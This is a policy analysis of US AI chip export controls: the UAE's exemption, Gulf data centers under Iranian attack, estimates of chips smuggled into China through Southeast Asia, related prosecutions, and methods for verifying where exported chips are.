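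Defenders of the UAE respond that its companies accept unusually close supervision. Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, argued that the upgrade would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary on it "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Months earlier, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, had praised G42's voluntary plan to track its chips and verify their users (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*).

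Such measures could give American officials better information than an ordinary license would, if they work and officials can see the results. But G42 agreed to them voluntarily, and the July rule does not make its exemption depend on them.

#### Reported conflicts of interest

Critics also questioned the administration's motives. Days before President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Sheikh Tahnoon, the Emirati national security adviser who controls G42, reportedly bought a 49% stake in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company founded by Trump's sons and others. The purchase became public a year later. According to press reports cited in the House letter, the Trump family received about $187 million from the deal.

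MGX used USD1, a digital token issued by World Liberty Financial and tied to the dollar, for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, CNBC reported in *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the July rule "corrupt" and wanted Lutnick and Kessler to testify about it.

CNBC found no evidence in the rule that these dealings influenced it. Kessler later testified that he had not discussed export restrictions on the UAE with World Liberty Financial or the president's family. According to the House letter, he did not answer when asked whether Lutnick had done so.

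The public record doesn't show whether the financial ties influenced the decisions. G42 received no more chips than Saudi Arabia's Humain in November 2025, so that approval did not favor the UAE. The July upgrade was special treatment, but the UAE's help in the war could also explain it. Still, the administration is asking people to trust an assessment it has not published, and the financial ties make that trust harder to justify.

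### Data centers in a war zone

The Iran war helped the UAE win its new status but also made it a more dangerous place to keep the chips. In March 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that hosted American forces. The attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guards declared regional facilities linked to 18 American technology companies legitimate targets. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE, the 1-gigawatt first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that the video included a map of the site beside Al Dhafra Air Base, where American aircraft are stationed. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centers in Bahrain again.

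By September, the UAE was revising its plans for the campus, according to six people cited in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters article republished by The Straits Times. It was likely to build several smaller sites around the country instead of one site of ten square miles. Officials were considering underground halls, air defenses and blast-resistant concrete, and might put military data centers inside mountains. Reuters could not establish whether the new plan had final approval.

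Two of the sources said the first phase was expected to go ahead with some added protection. G42 replied that work was on schedule and that it continually reviewed the details for security and resilience, according to 财联社's *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Reuters report. The first two buildings were completed in December, which supports G42's account of the early work.

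Technology executives had also played down the danger. Combs (2026) reported in *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* that a speaker at a forum in June said major companies "aren't going to walk away" from the Gulf. Companies have a reason to stay because they have already spent money on buildings and power, but the cost of new projects has changed. Before the war, developers in the UAE took about 22 months on average to connect a 100-megawatt data center, slightly less than the two years typical in the United States. Just Security estimated that the return from building in the UAE would probably fall below the American return if construction took six months longer, building costs other than computing equipment rose by 10%, and war insurance cost 0.5% of the investment each year.

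These problems could keep chip exports well below what the July rule allows and make diversion harder to detect. If the UAE dispersed its data centers, inspectors would have more sites to visit, some of them underground or under military guard. After an attack, inspectors might struggle to tell whether missing chips had been destroyed or removed. There is no public evidence that anyone has used the war to divert chips in this way.

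### Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the other Gulf states

The July rule changed only the UAE's status. Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman have been subject to the license requirement since October 2023, and the new rule does not exempt them. Humain can buy chips under its November 2025 approval, but it does not have G42's license-free access. Qatari companies also took part in the AI deals announced around President Trump's 2025 visit, but they still needed licenses.

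Israel is not in A:5, so the UAE's approved recipients can use some license exceptions that Israeli buyers cannot. But an ordinary Israeli company, unlike an ordinary Emirati one, can still buy H100s without a license.

Just Security expects Saudi Arabia, other Gulf states and Israel to seek the same treatment as the UAE, and Morgan Lewis expects BIS to use the July rule as its template. On July 14, Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace the Diffusion Rule and would concentrate on other rules. A country that wants better terms may therefore have to negotiate its own agreement and list of approved buyers, with no published worldwide cap on the total.

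## How restricted chips have reached China through third countries

Smugglers have probably brought hundreds of thousands of restricted AI chips into China since 2023. In the main public cases where the route is known, the chips passed through Southeast Asia or Taiwan, not the Gulf. This raises doubts about the Middle East license requirement, which BIS introduced partly to stop diversion, although Gulf cases might be missing from the record for several reasons. The evidence on smuggling consists of researchers' estimates, journalists' interviews with sellers, and criminal cases, most of which courts have not decided.

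### A forecast from October 2023

Grunewald and Aird (2023), researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, tried to estimate how large the smuggling trade was and how large it could become. Their paper, *AI chip smuggling into China*, came out about two weeks before BIS extended its license requirement to the Gulf. They knew of only one earlier estimate. They guessed that hundreds of restricted chips would reach China in 2023, with a 95% range of 25 to 5,000. Few Chinese companies had much reason to smuggle while they could still legally buy the A800 and H800.

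They then asked how many chips smugglers could bring in during 2025 if they aimed for large quantities and the United States took no new steps to stop them. They simulated two methods and combined the results with their own judgment:

| Method | Central estimate for 2025 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Many shell companies place small orders with distributors | 1,500 | 10 to 190,000 |
| A few cloud companies, acting as fronts, place bulk orders | 14,000 | 900 to 210,000 |
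| Overall judgment | 5,500 | 150 to 200,000 |

The second method assumes that about two cloud companies each buy 8,000 chips a year and send 80% of them to China, for a total of 12,800 chips. The simulation drew each of the three inputs from a wide range, so its central estimate differs slightly from that total.

The weakest part of the 2023 forecast was its guesswork about how many front companies there would be and how much they would risk ordering. The forecasters acknowledged relying partly on "abstract reasoning and conjecture". Their overall figure also reflected a sense that smuggling is harder in practice than it looks. The forecast seems to have been too low. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that about 280,000 chips were smuggled in 2025, above the top of the 2023 range. One likely reason is that the October 2023 rule cut off China's legal supply of the A800 and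 H800.

Grunewald and Aird's view of the Gulf has proved more accurate. They named ten likely transit countries: India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Taiwan, Thailand, the UAE and Vietnam. They expected the planned license requirement for exports to some Middle Eastern countries to reduce smuggling through shell companies by perhaps 10%, and suggested that BIS consider requiring licenses for exports to the other likely transit countries too.

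### Chinese sellers and the 2025 estimate

Journalists found Chinese vendors selling a few A100s at a time in mid-2023, and a much larger trade a year later. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2024 that more than 70 distributors were advertising restricted chips online, and its reporters contacted 25 of them. The following month, the New York Times found nearly 100 stores offering them, and one vendor described a single order of 2,000 chips. The Information reported that a Chinese company ordered about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, through a Malaysian company that a broker had helped it set up. The chips spent some weeks in a Malaysian data center and then went to China.

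CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) combined this reporting with a search of three Chinese websites. The researchers found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. If the other sellers had similar stocks, the total was:

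(57 × 1,200) + (75 × 400) = 98,400 chips

CNAS warned that some online listings were probably fake or offered counterfeit chips, and that the largest deals were probably never listed online. It treated the listings mainly as evidence that a market existed. It also found that smuggled chips cost little more than legal chips in the United States and arrived within weeks, which suggests that they were not very scarce in 2024.

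For its own estimate, CNAS multiplied the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sold. It assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. The middle of these ranges, on a logarithmic scale, is about 75 vendors selling 130 chips a month:

75 × 130 × 12 = 117,000 chips a year

The full model, which also allowed for front companies in the cloud business, gave a median of about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024. It assigned a 20% chance that smugglers were using both methods that year. CNAS gave a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, and Epoch AI reports its 90% range as 20,000 to 800,000.

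The weakest assumption in CNAS's estimate is the number of chips each vendor sold. News reports suggested an average of about 200 a year, but CNAS used this as the low end of its range because it knew of several single orders of 2,000 or more. If the average was 200, then 75 vendors would have sold about 15,000 chips in 2024, roughly a ninth of CNAS's median estimate. Several vendors may also have been offering the same stock, which would make the market look larger than it was.

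### Prosecutions in Singapore and the United States

In February 2025, Singapore charged three people with fraud for allegedly misrepresenting the final destination of servers containing Nvidia chips that went from Singapore to Malaysia. Prosecutors valued the transactions at $390 million. Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling has two entries, for $140 million and $250 million, that add up to this amount and cover about 15,600 H100s. Because the charges concern false statements, a conviction would not by itself prove that the servers reached China.

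The largest American case became public in March 2026, when prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro. One of them, co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, had been arrested by March 19. According to *AI Chip Smuggling*, a note by the British research group BISI, the men allegedly diverted servers to China in 2024 and 2025 through Taiwan and Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia. They allegedly used false documents, as well as dummy equipment to get through audits.

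News reports usually value the case at $2.5 billion, the amount prosecutors say an intermediary company spent on servers from Super Micro. According to Epoch AI, prosecutors explicitly place only $510 million worth of servers in China in the indictment, from shipments in April and May 2025. But they also wrote that the intermediary could not have stored or used all the servers it bought, and that most went to China through brokers. Epoch AI therefore assumed that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth had been diverted. It estimated that the full purchase contained about 80,000 chips.

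On December 8, 2026, the Justice Department announced an expanded indictment that added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Sam Shao. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that Shao allegedly used his own companies to hide the real customers for server orders. Some of those customers allegedly had ties to the Chinese military, and the department said one of Shao's companies develops parts for missile and radar systems. If prosecutors prove this, the case will be much more relevant to the controls' military purpose than the sales to startups and app developers that reporters found in 2023. Liaw is awaiting trial.

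Also in March 2026, the FBI's investigation of another group led to the arrest of two Americans and a person from Hong Kong. They had allegedly ordered 750 servers, worth about $170 million, and signed false certificates stating the equipment was not going to China. At eight chips per server, the order would have covered 6,000 chips. BISI describes the accusation but does not trace any of these servers to China.

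The evidence for smaller cases is stronger in some respects. Epoch AI lists 1,776 H100s in a case against the company Hao Global, and says a plea deal supports the belief that they reached China. It also lists about 1,600 H100s in a case involving ALX Solutions and 400 A100s in one involving Janford Realtor. In *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, Dennis (2026) found the same pattern of shell companies and false paperwork in four federal cases since 2025.

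### Megaspeed

The most disputed case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore with data centers in Malaysia. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) traces it to a company registered in 2015 as 7Road International. From 2023 to November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, with at least 136,000 processors, according to press reporting quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia had counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 processors at Megaspeed's sites, about 50,000 fewer than the reported imports.

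A gap between imports and an inventory is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show where the missing chips are. Some could have been in storage, in transit, or at a site that Nvidia had not counted. For this reason, Epoch AI treated Megaspeed as a weaker case than Super Micro and allowed for the possibility that none of the 50,000 chips had gone to China.

US officials have since confirmed part of this account. CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that American and Singaporean officials checked the company in person in June 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month, according to US authorities cited in Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). In November 2026, the authorities confirmed that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation, and the Commerce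 Department put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country's investigation would continue, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026).

In the December indictment, prosecutors allege that Shao placed server orders for Megaspeed and for customers in China while concealing who the orders were for. CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026) describes Shao as the head of a Chinese electronics company who works with Megaspeed. The three defendants are individuals, and no court has ruled on whether Megaspeed knowingly diverted chips.

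Megaspeed says it takes export law seriously and cooperated with US inspections. It hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its processors and review its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A full count would either find the missing chips or confirm the gap. But Megaspeed is paying for the work, so outsiders will need to see serial numbers and locations before they can rely on the count.

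Nvidia says it is cooperating with law enforcement, according to *Suspects conspired to divert Nvidia products to China, US Justice Department claims* (Combs, 2026). It stopped sales in June 2025, which suggests that it had concerns by then. The US investigation had begun the year before, and the public record does not show what Nvidia knew about its customer during that time.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 and 2025

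Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents draws on many of these cases. H100 equivalents measure computing speed, so a newer Blackwell chip counts as more than two H100s. The estimate corresponds to about 466,000 actual chips.

Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. For the first, it added up public allegations about chips leaving the legal supply chain, totaling nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. It reduced this total because some allegations may be false and some diverted chips may never have reached China, then increased it to account for undiscovered smuggling.

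The second adjustment matters most. Suppose that half of the alleged chips, about 150,000 H100 equivalents, really did reach China. The total depends on what share of all smuggling those chips represent:

| Share of smuggling discovered | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

These simplified results are close to those of Epoch AI's full model, which used the allegations to produce a median of 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The 25% detection rate is the weakest assumption. Epoch AI based it partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and there is no good evidence that investigators discover chip smuggling at a similar rate.

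The other method started with vendors in China. Like CNAS, Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors by their sales, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, which gave a median of 700,000. Combining the two methods produced the published median, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, estimated a total of 452,000 H100 equivalents over the same two years. The three estimates broadly agree, but they are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed much of CNAS's model of Chinese vendors. Erich Grunewald worked on both the 2023 forecast and the CNAS estimate. Epoch AI's count of allegations is the main new evidence, since it doesn't depend on how many chips a typical vendor sells.

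Epoch AI may have counted some servers twice in its entries for Super Micro and Megaspeed, which account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100 equivalents in its list of diversion cases. In April 2026, Epoch AI believed that the intermediary in the Super Micro case was a different company from Megaspeed and that Megaspeed used other suppliers. The December indictment connects Megaspeed to the Super Micro case, though Megaspeed and the intermediary may still be separate companies.

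### Southeast Asia and the Gulf

The table groups the main cases by the countries the chips allegedly crossed. It leaves out individual Chinese vendors, whose suppliers are mostly unknown.

| Transit countries | Case | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Order through a broker, reported in 2024 | 2,400 H100s, $120 million | Press investigation |
| Singapore and Malaysia | Fraud case in Singapore | $390 million in servers | Three people charged in 2025 |
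| Singapore and Malaysia | Megaspeed | About 50,000 chips unaccounted for | Criminal investigation, trade blacklist |
| Taiwan, Malaysia and others in Southeast Asia | Super Micro | $2.5 billion in servers, at least $510 million allegedly traced to China | Liaw awaiting trial, indictment expanded in December 2026 |
| Not identified in the accounts above | Order for 750 servers | $170 million | Three people arrested in 2026 |
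| Not identified in the accounts above | Hao Global | 1,776 H100s | Plea deal |
| Not identified in the accounts above | ALX Solutions | About 1,600 H100s | Alleged |
| Not identified in the accounts above | Janford Realtor | 400 A100s | Alleged |

All four cases with a known route involve Malaysia, two also involve Singapore, and one involves Taiwan. None involves the Middle East. The October 2023 rule did not require a license for ordinary buyers in Malaysia, Singapore or Taiwan, so these cases fit the criticism that BIS had put its checks in the wrong places.

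People in the trade told the Financial Times that merchants in Malaysia, Japan and Indonesia often sent servers or processors to Hong Kong and then across the border to Shenzhen. CNAS noted that Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, and doubted that the region needed so many chips. Revenue is weaker evidence than a traced shipment, because a company billed in Singapore may install its servers elsewhere.

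Four cases are too few to rule out smuggling through the Gulf. If half of all smuggling cases ran through the Gulf, and investigators were equally likely to discover each case, the chance that all four known routes would lie elsewhere would be about 6% (0.5⁴). If a tenth did, the chance would be about 66%. The four cases are therefore good evidence that the Gulf was not the main route, but very weak evidence about whether it was a minor one.

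Investigators are also more likely to discover some cases than others. One discovery often leads to another involving the same brokers or suppliers, so known cases tend to cluster in one region. Reporters may also find it harder to examine a state-backed data center in Abu Dhabi than a commercial one in Malaysia. But BIS already had an enforcement officer in Dubai, as well as one in Singapore, when Grunewald and Aird wrote their study. In 2025, CNAS found that a single officer was covering all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, so unusually heavy policing can't explain the cases there.

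The license requirement may also explain the lack of Gulf cases, since a smuggler could avoid it by buying in Malaysia. But the cases would also be missing if smugglers had never planned to use the Gulf. Nobody can tell these explanations apart without knowing what would have happened if Gulf sales had stayed unlicensed.

The evidence also mostly predates the large shipments to G42 and Humain, which had barely begun in December 2025, when Epoch AI's estimate ends. Cases can take years to become public, and Epoch AI notes a long gap between BIS's hold on shipments to the Super Micro intermediary and the indictment. If someone diverted chips from the UAE under the July 2026 rule, the public might not learn of it until well after 2027. These cases and estimates also exclude the renting of chips in the Gulf by Chinese companies, which is a separate legal question.

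### Nvidia's case against large-scale smuggling

Nvidia has long doubted that smuggling happens on a large scale. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said there is "no evidence" of chip diversion, according to the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that disputes the claim. The company also argues that its large servers are hard to hide and of little use without Nvidia's support. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) quotes Nvidia as saying that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit".

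Taken literally, the "no evidence" claim is wrong, because the Hao Global plea deal contradicts it, even though that case concerns only 1,776 chips. The practical arguments deserve more attention because they could explain why smuggling might stay small.

Size does make servers easier to count. Megaspeed came under suspicion partly because Nvidia's count fell far short of the company's imports. CNAS expected that a fake cloud company would have to keep some of its chips, since a data center with low electricity use and no maintenance requests would look suspicious. Having to keep some chips limits how much one company can divert, but a company that keeps half of a very large order can still divert thousands.

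An inspection does not guarantee that the servers will stay where they are. The Malaysian order for 2,400 H100s was so large that Nvidia required its own staff to visit the site, according to reporting quoted by Epoch AI. The chips later went to China. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants used replica servers to pass US inspections after the real ones had left.

It is harder to judge how much buyers of smuggled chips need Nvidia's support. A person who had helped place a large Nvidia order told Grunewald and Aird that the only later contact with the company was about replacing broken chips. That is one buyer's experience, and the newest systems may need more help. But the Financial Times reported that buyers in China spent more than $1 billion on smuggled chips between April and July 2025, and that the B200, then one of Nvidia's newest chips, was the most sought-after.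 This suggests that buyers are confident they can manage, since they would probably not have spent so much on chips that often failed to work. There is no public data on how much of this equipment is running or how well it performs.

Widespread smuggling could persuade BIS to restrict sales to more countries, which gives Nvidia a reason both to prevent smuggling and to downplay it. CNAS found that exporters had limited knowledge of who ended up with their products and little incentive to learn more than the law required.

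### Smuggled chips and China's other supply

Epoch AI estimates that the nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents in public allegations equal about a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself. That puts the rest of China's supply at about 1.2 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Adding the smuggled chips gives:

| Epoch AI estimate | Smuggled H100 equivalents | Share of China's total |
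|---|---|---|
| Lower end | 290,000 | 19% |
| Median | 660,000 | 35% |
| Upper end | 1.6 million | 57% |

At the lower end, smuggling was a useful addition to the supplies China could get without breaking US rules. At the upper end, it was China's main source of AI computing. The median is about 3% of the world's total, close to what the American AI developer xAI had at the time.

For comparison, China legally imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between 2024 and April 2025. The H20 is a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the October 2023 limits. In total arithmetic speed, those imports equaled about 220,000 H100s, a third of the median estimate for smuggling. This somewhat understates the H20's value, because arithmetic speed matters more for training models than for running them.

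CNAS's estimate for 2024 alone is much lower. Its median estimate is that smuggled chips provided 10% of the computing power for training that China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%. For running finished models, the median is 6% and the range is 1% to 30%. Epoch AI's figure is higher partly because smuggling grew in 2025. Epoch estimates that smugglers moved three times as much computing power that year as in 2024, largely because they had switched to Blackwell chips.

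The estimates also depend on what counts as China's own supply. CNAS included Huawei chips made with two to three million pieces of silicon from TSMC in Taiwan, which it calculated were enough for 750,000 to 1.125 million Ascend 910C processors. US investigators were examining TSMC's role in 2025 because export controls were supposed to keep Huawei from using TSMC's factories. If those sales broke the rules, some of China's apparent domestic production also came through a third country, as silicon for Huawei's chips rather than as finished Nvidia servers.

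Changes in US policy also affected demand for smuggled chips. In April 2025, the Trump administration required licenses for the H20, cutting off the main legal supply. The surge reported by the Financial Times began that month. The administration lifted the restriction in July, but China then discouraged its companies from importing the chip. Epoch AI could not tell whether smuggling recovered afterward, or whether the recent arrests had reduced it.

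## Checking where chips are after they are sold

A license can require a data center in Abu Dhabi to keep its chips on site, but BIS also needs a way to check whether they are still there. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly passed US inspections by using replica servers.

In September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald rated ten ways to check on exported chips. They thought BIS, exporters or outside auditors could put each into practice within about a year.

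| Method | What it checks | Effectiveness | Maturity | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Location | High | Established | Invasive |
| Random requests to return chips | Location | High | New | Relatively invasive |
| Timing a chip's reply to a server | Location | High | New | Not invasive |
| Remote inspection by fixed camera | Location | Medium | Relatively established | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
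| Video tour directed by an auditor | Location | Medium | Relatively established | Relatively invasive |
| Stricter customer checks | Buyer | Medium | Established | Not invasive |
| Audits of customer checks | Buyer | Medium | Relatively established | Not invasive |
| Audits of computing sold by cloud companies | Use | Medium | New | Relatively invasive |
| Tracing export documents | Location | Low | Relatively established | Not invasive |
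| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Use | Low | Relatively established | Not invasive |

A high rating means a method is hard to evade, even for a well-funded organization linked to a foreign state. A sophisticated smuggler could evade a method rated medium, and a smuggler with moderate resources could evade one rated low. The ratings are based on judgment rather than tests, and some look generous, such as the high rating for on-site inspection despite the replica servers.

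All three methods with a high rating check location, while those that check buyers and uses rate no higher than medium. The best tools therefore work against re-shipment but are much less useful against a Chinese developer who rents chips that stay in the Gulf.

### Customer checks and paperwork

Exporters already collect a customer's name, address, incorporation date and financial statements. For high-risk orders, Avellar and Grunewald propose also collecting the names of executives and large shareholders, the full chain of ownership, and the address where the chips will run. The exporter would screen all of these against US restricted lists. Commercial software can do much of the searching, but it misses any link that its database lacks.

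BIS could also require an outside audit of these checks whenever a customer buys more than a set number of chips in a year. An exporter might try to avoid scrutiny by not reporting that a customer had passed this threshold, so BIS would have to compare exporters' reports with its own license and shipping records.

Auditors can also trace a random sample of chips through their paperwork, from the sales contract to the shipping documents to the data center's intake log. This can catch an American company or its foreign subsidiary selling directly to a prohibited buyer, but not a competent forger. Comparing a customer's declared use with its business would flag a small biology laboratory that ordered thousands of chips, but not a front company registered as a cloud provider.

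### On-site inspections and BIS's reach

Before an inspection, the data center's owner sends BIS or an auditor its license, a list of serial numbers and a plan of the server racks. The inspectors then compare a random sample of chips with the list. In the Super Micro case, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to check the credentials of the people they meet, look for altered stickers and test whether the equipment works. A stronger test is to switch on a chip and verify its identity using its built-in cryptographic key.

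Inspectors don't have to examine every chip. Suppose 5% of a site's chips are missing. A randomly chosen chip then has a 95% chance of being present, and the chance that all 60 chips in a sample are present is:

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

A check of 60 chips therefore finds at least one gap about 95% of the time. The size of the site hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample. The share of missing chips matters a great deal:

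| Share of chips missing | Chance that a check of 60 finds a gap | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | About 3,000 |

A small theft from a very large site is hard to detect with spot checks. The first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus could hold about 350,000 chips. If someone removed 1,000 of them, a check of 60 randomly chosen chips would find at least one missing only about 16% of the time.

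The inspector must also spread the sample across the building. Chips often sit eight to a server, and a smuggler would probably take whole servers. Checking all 64 chips in eight servers is therefore equivalent to only eight separate checks, which would detect a 5% loss about 34% of the time. Missing chips don't prove smuggling, because some chips fail and are replaced. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year.

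BIS has few people to make the visits. It has an export control officer in the UAE, and CNAS found in 2025 that a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. These officers are responsible for every kind of dual-use good, not only chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a crackdown on smuggling as almost impossible with BIS's resources.

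The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, less than a fifth of what one intermediary allegedly spent on Super Micro servers. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would be enough, and suggest that BIS accredit private auditors, a system that does not yet exist. If data centers chose and paid their own auditors, those auditors would have a reason to be lenient.

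### A register of chips

To notice that a chip is missing, an inspector has to know that it should be there. BIS's license and export records show how many chips a company has received over time, but not how many it still has. BIS's general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, although data centers in the validated end user program must keep them.

Avellar and Grunewald build on an earlier CNAS proposal for a chip register. In their version, BIS would record each chip's serial number and owner. Ideally, the register would include chips that foreign companies resell to one another, but BIS would need help from those companies and their governments.

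A register would also let BIS check chips without visiting the data center. BIS could pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would examine the chips and send them back. If 5% of the chips were missing, 60 requests would probably include at least one of them, just as in an inspection of 60 chips. BIS could lend replacement chips to keep the servers running.

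A determined smuggler might still fly a few chips back from Hong Kong to Abu Dhabi in time. Requiring owners to use an established courier would make this harder, because the tracking record would show where the parcel was sent from. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognize a replica or a swapped serial number. To limit the cost, Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

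### Cameras and seals

Cameras could watch the chips between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, uses cameras in sealed housings that show signs of tampering. UN weapons inspectors also installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands in Iraq.

In a data center, each camera would sign its footage with a built-in cryptographic key and sit in view of another camera, which would record any tampering. Laser scanners could detect movement around the racks, so an intruder would have to fool several systems at once. If fixed cameras were impractical, an employee could carry a camera through the building while an auditor gave directions.

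The main danger is fake video, because software can now generate a convincing scene in real time. To guard against this, the auditor might ask the employee to open a particular rack or hold up a code. These precautions help, but Avellar and Grunewald still rate both video methods below an in-person visit.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors concentrated on the facilities that Iraq had declared and missed a secret nuclear weapons program. Similarly, a camera in a registered data center cannot show what is happening in an unregistered one.

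### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification uses the time a signal takes to travel. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and returns it. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip replied and measures how long the reply took.

A signal in optical fiber travels about 200,000 km per second. If a server in Abu Dhabi receives a reply within 8 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most:

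200,000 km per second × 0.008 seconds = 1,600 km

That is the distance there and back, so the chip is within about 800 km. This table gives approximate straight-line distances from Abu Dhabi and the fastest possible reply by fiber:

| Place | Distance | Fastest reply |
|---|---|---|
| Dubai | 120 km | 1.2 ms |
| Doha, Qatar | 300 km | 3 ms |
| Shiraz, Iran | 600 km | 6 ms |
| Riyadh, Saudi Arabia | 780 km | 7.8 ms |
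| Western edge of China | 2,400 km | 24 ms |
| Shenzhen, China | 6,000 km | 60 ms |

An 8-millisecond reply rules out China, because even a radio signal, which travels at about 300,000 km per second, could cover no more than 1,200 km each way in that time. But the reply does not prove that the chip is in the UAE, or rule out Iran, which is also under a US arms embargo. A reply within 2 milliseconds would put the chip within 200 km and exclude the Iranian mainland. Landmark servers in several places would narrow the area further.

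A slow reply is much less informative. Real cables rarely run straight, and network equipment adds delay, so a chip in Abu Dhabi might take 30 milliseconds to answer. Owners can also slow a reply on purpose. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler could lease a private fiber line to make a distant chip seem closer. This would work only if the test allowed for ordinary network delays when it converted time into distance, because no cable can beat the limits in the table. A smuggler who took over a landmark server could fake the measurement.

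The method has two larger gaps. A chip in a warehouse or on a ship can't respond, so BIS wouldn't detect diversion in transit until the chip was due to start running. A smuggled chip can also run without contacting the server. BIS would know that the chip had stopped responding but not where it was, and would have to investigate whether it was stolen, switched off or broken.

Timing also cannot reveal who is using the chip. The reply identifies the chip, and the server uses the reply's timing to estimate the chip's distance. If a company in Shenzhen rents a chip in Abu Dhabi, the chip sends the same reply from the same place as it would if an Emirati university were using it.

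#### Nvidia's software

Engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing a version that would time how long chips take to reply to its own servers. This version was reportedly due to appear first on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centers. Nvidia told Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article.

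Customers choose whether to install the software, and smugglers presumably would not. It could still help an honest company find stolen chips or prove to BIS that its chips were where they were supposed to be.

### Features built into chips

Most of these checks can only detect a diverted chip. Suitable built-in controls could also make the chip less useful to whoever diverted it. BIS asked about such controls in October 2023, when it described chips that could work quickly only in groups of up to 256.

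Ansari assesses a related idea called on-chip metering, which would count a chip's operations. One design gives the chip an allowance that shrinks as the chip runs and that only a new digital license can renew. A smuggled chip would eventually use up its allowance. Up to 10,000 security blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, would guard the chip's essential circuits. Together they would have fewer than 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

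Another design puts the controls in a single processor inside a protected enclosure. This is easier to defend, but it gives an attacker a single target and might slow the chip down. The cheapest option would adapt the counters already in H100s. But engineers built those counters to find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's own software.

None of these designs was ready in April 2026, when Ansari rated metering as needing more research. He cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough data centers to have the new chips. On that schedule, the controls would be widespread in late 2031 at the earliest. Ansari also argues that the controls do not have to be impossible to break, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find.

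### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of location checking. In May 2025, eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to add location-verification technology to their chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Bill Foster, a Democrat and former physicist who cosponsored the bill, had earlier planned to prevent unlicensed chips from starting as well, Reuters reported.

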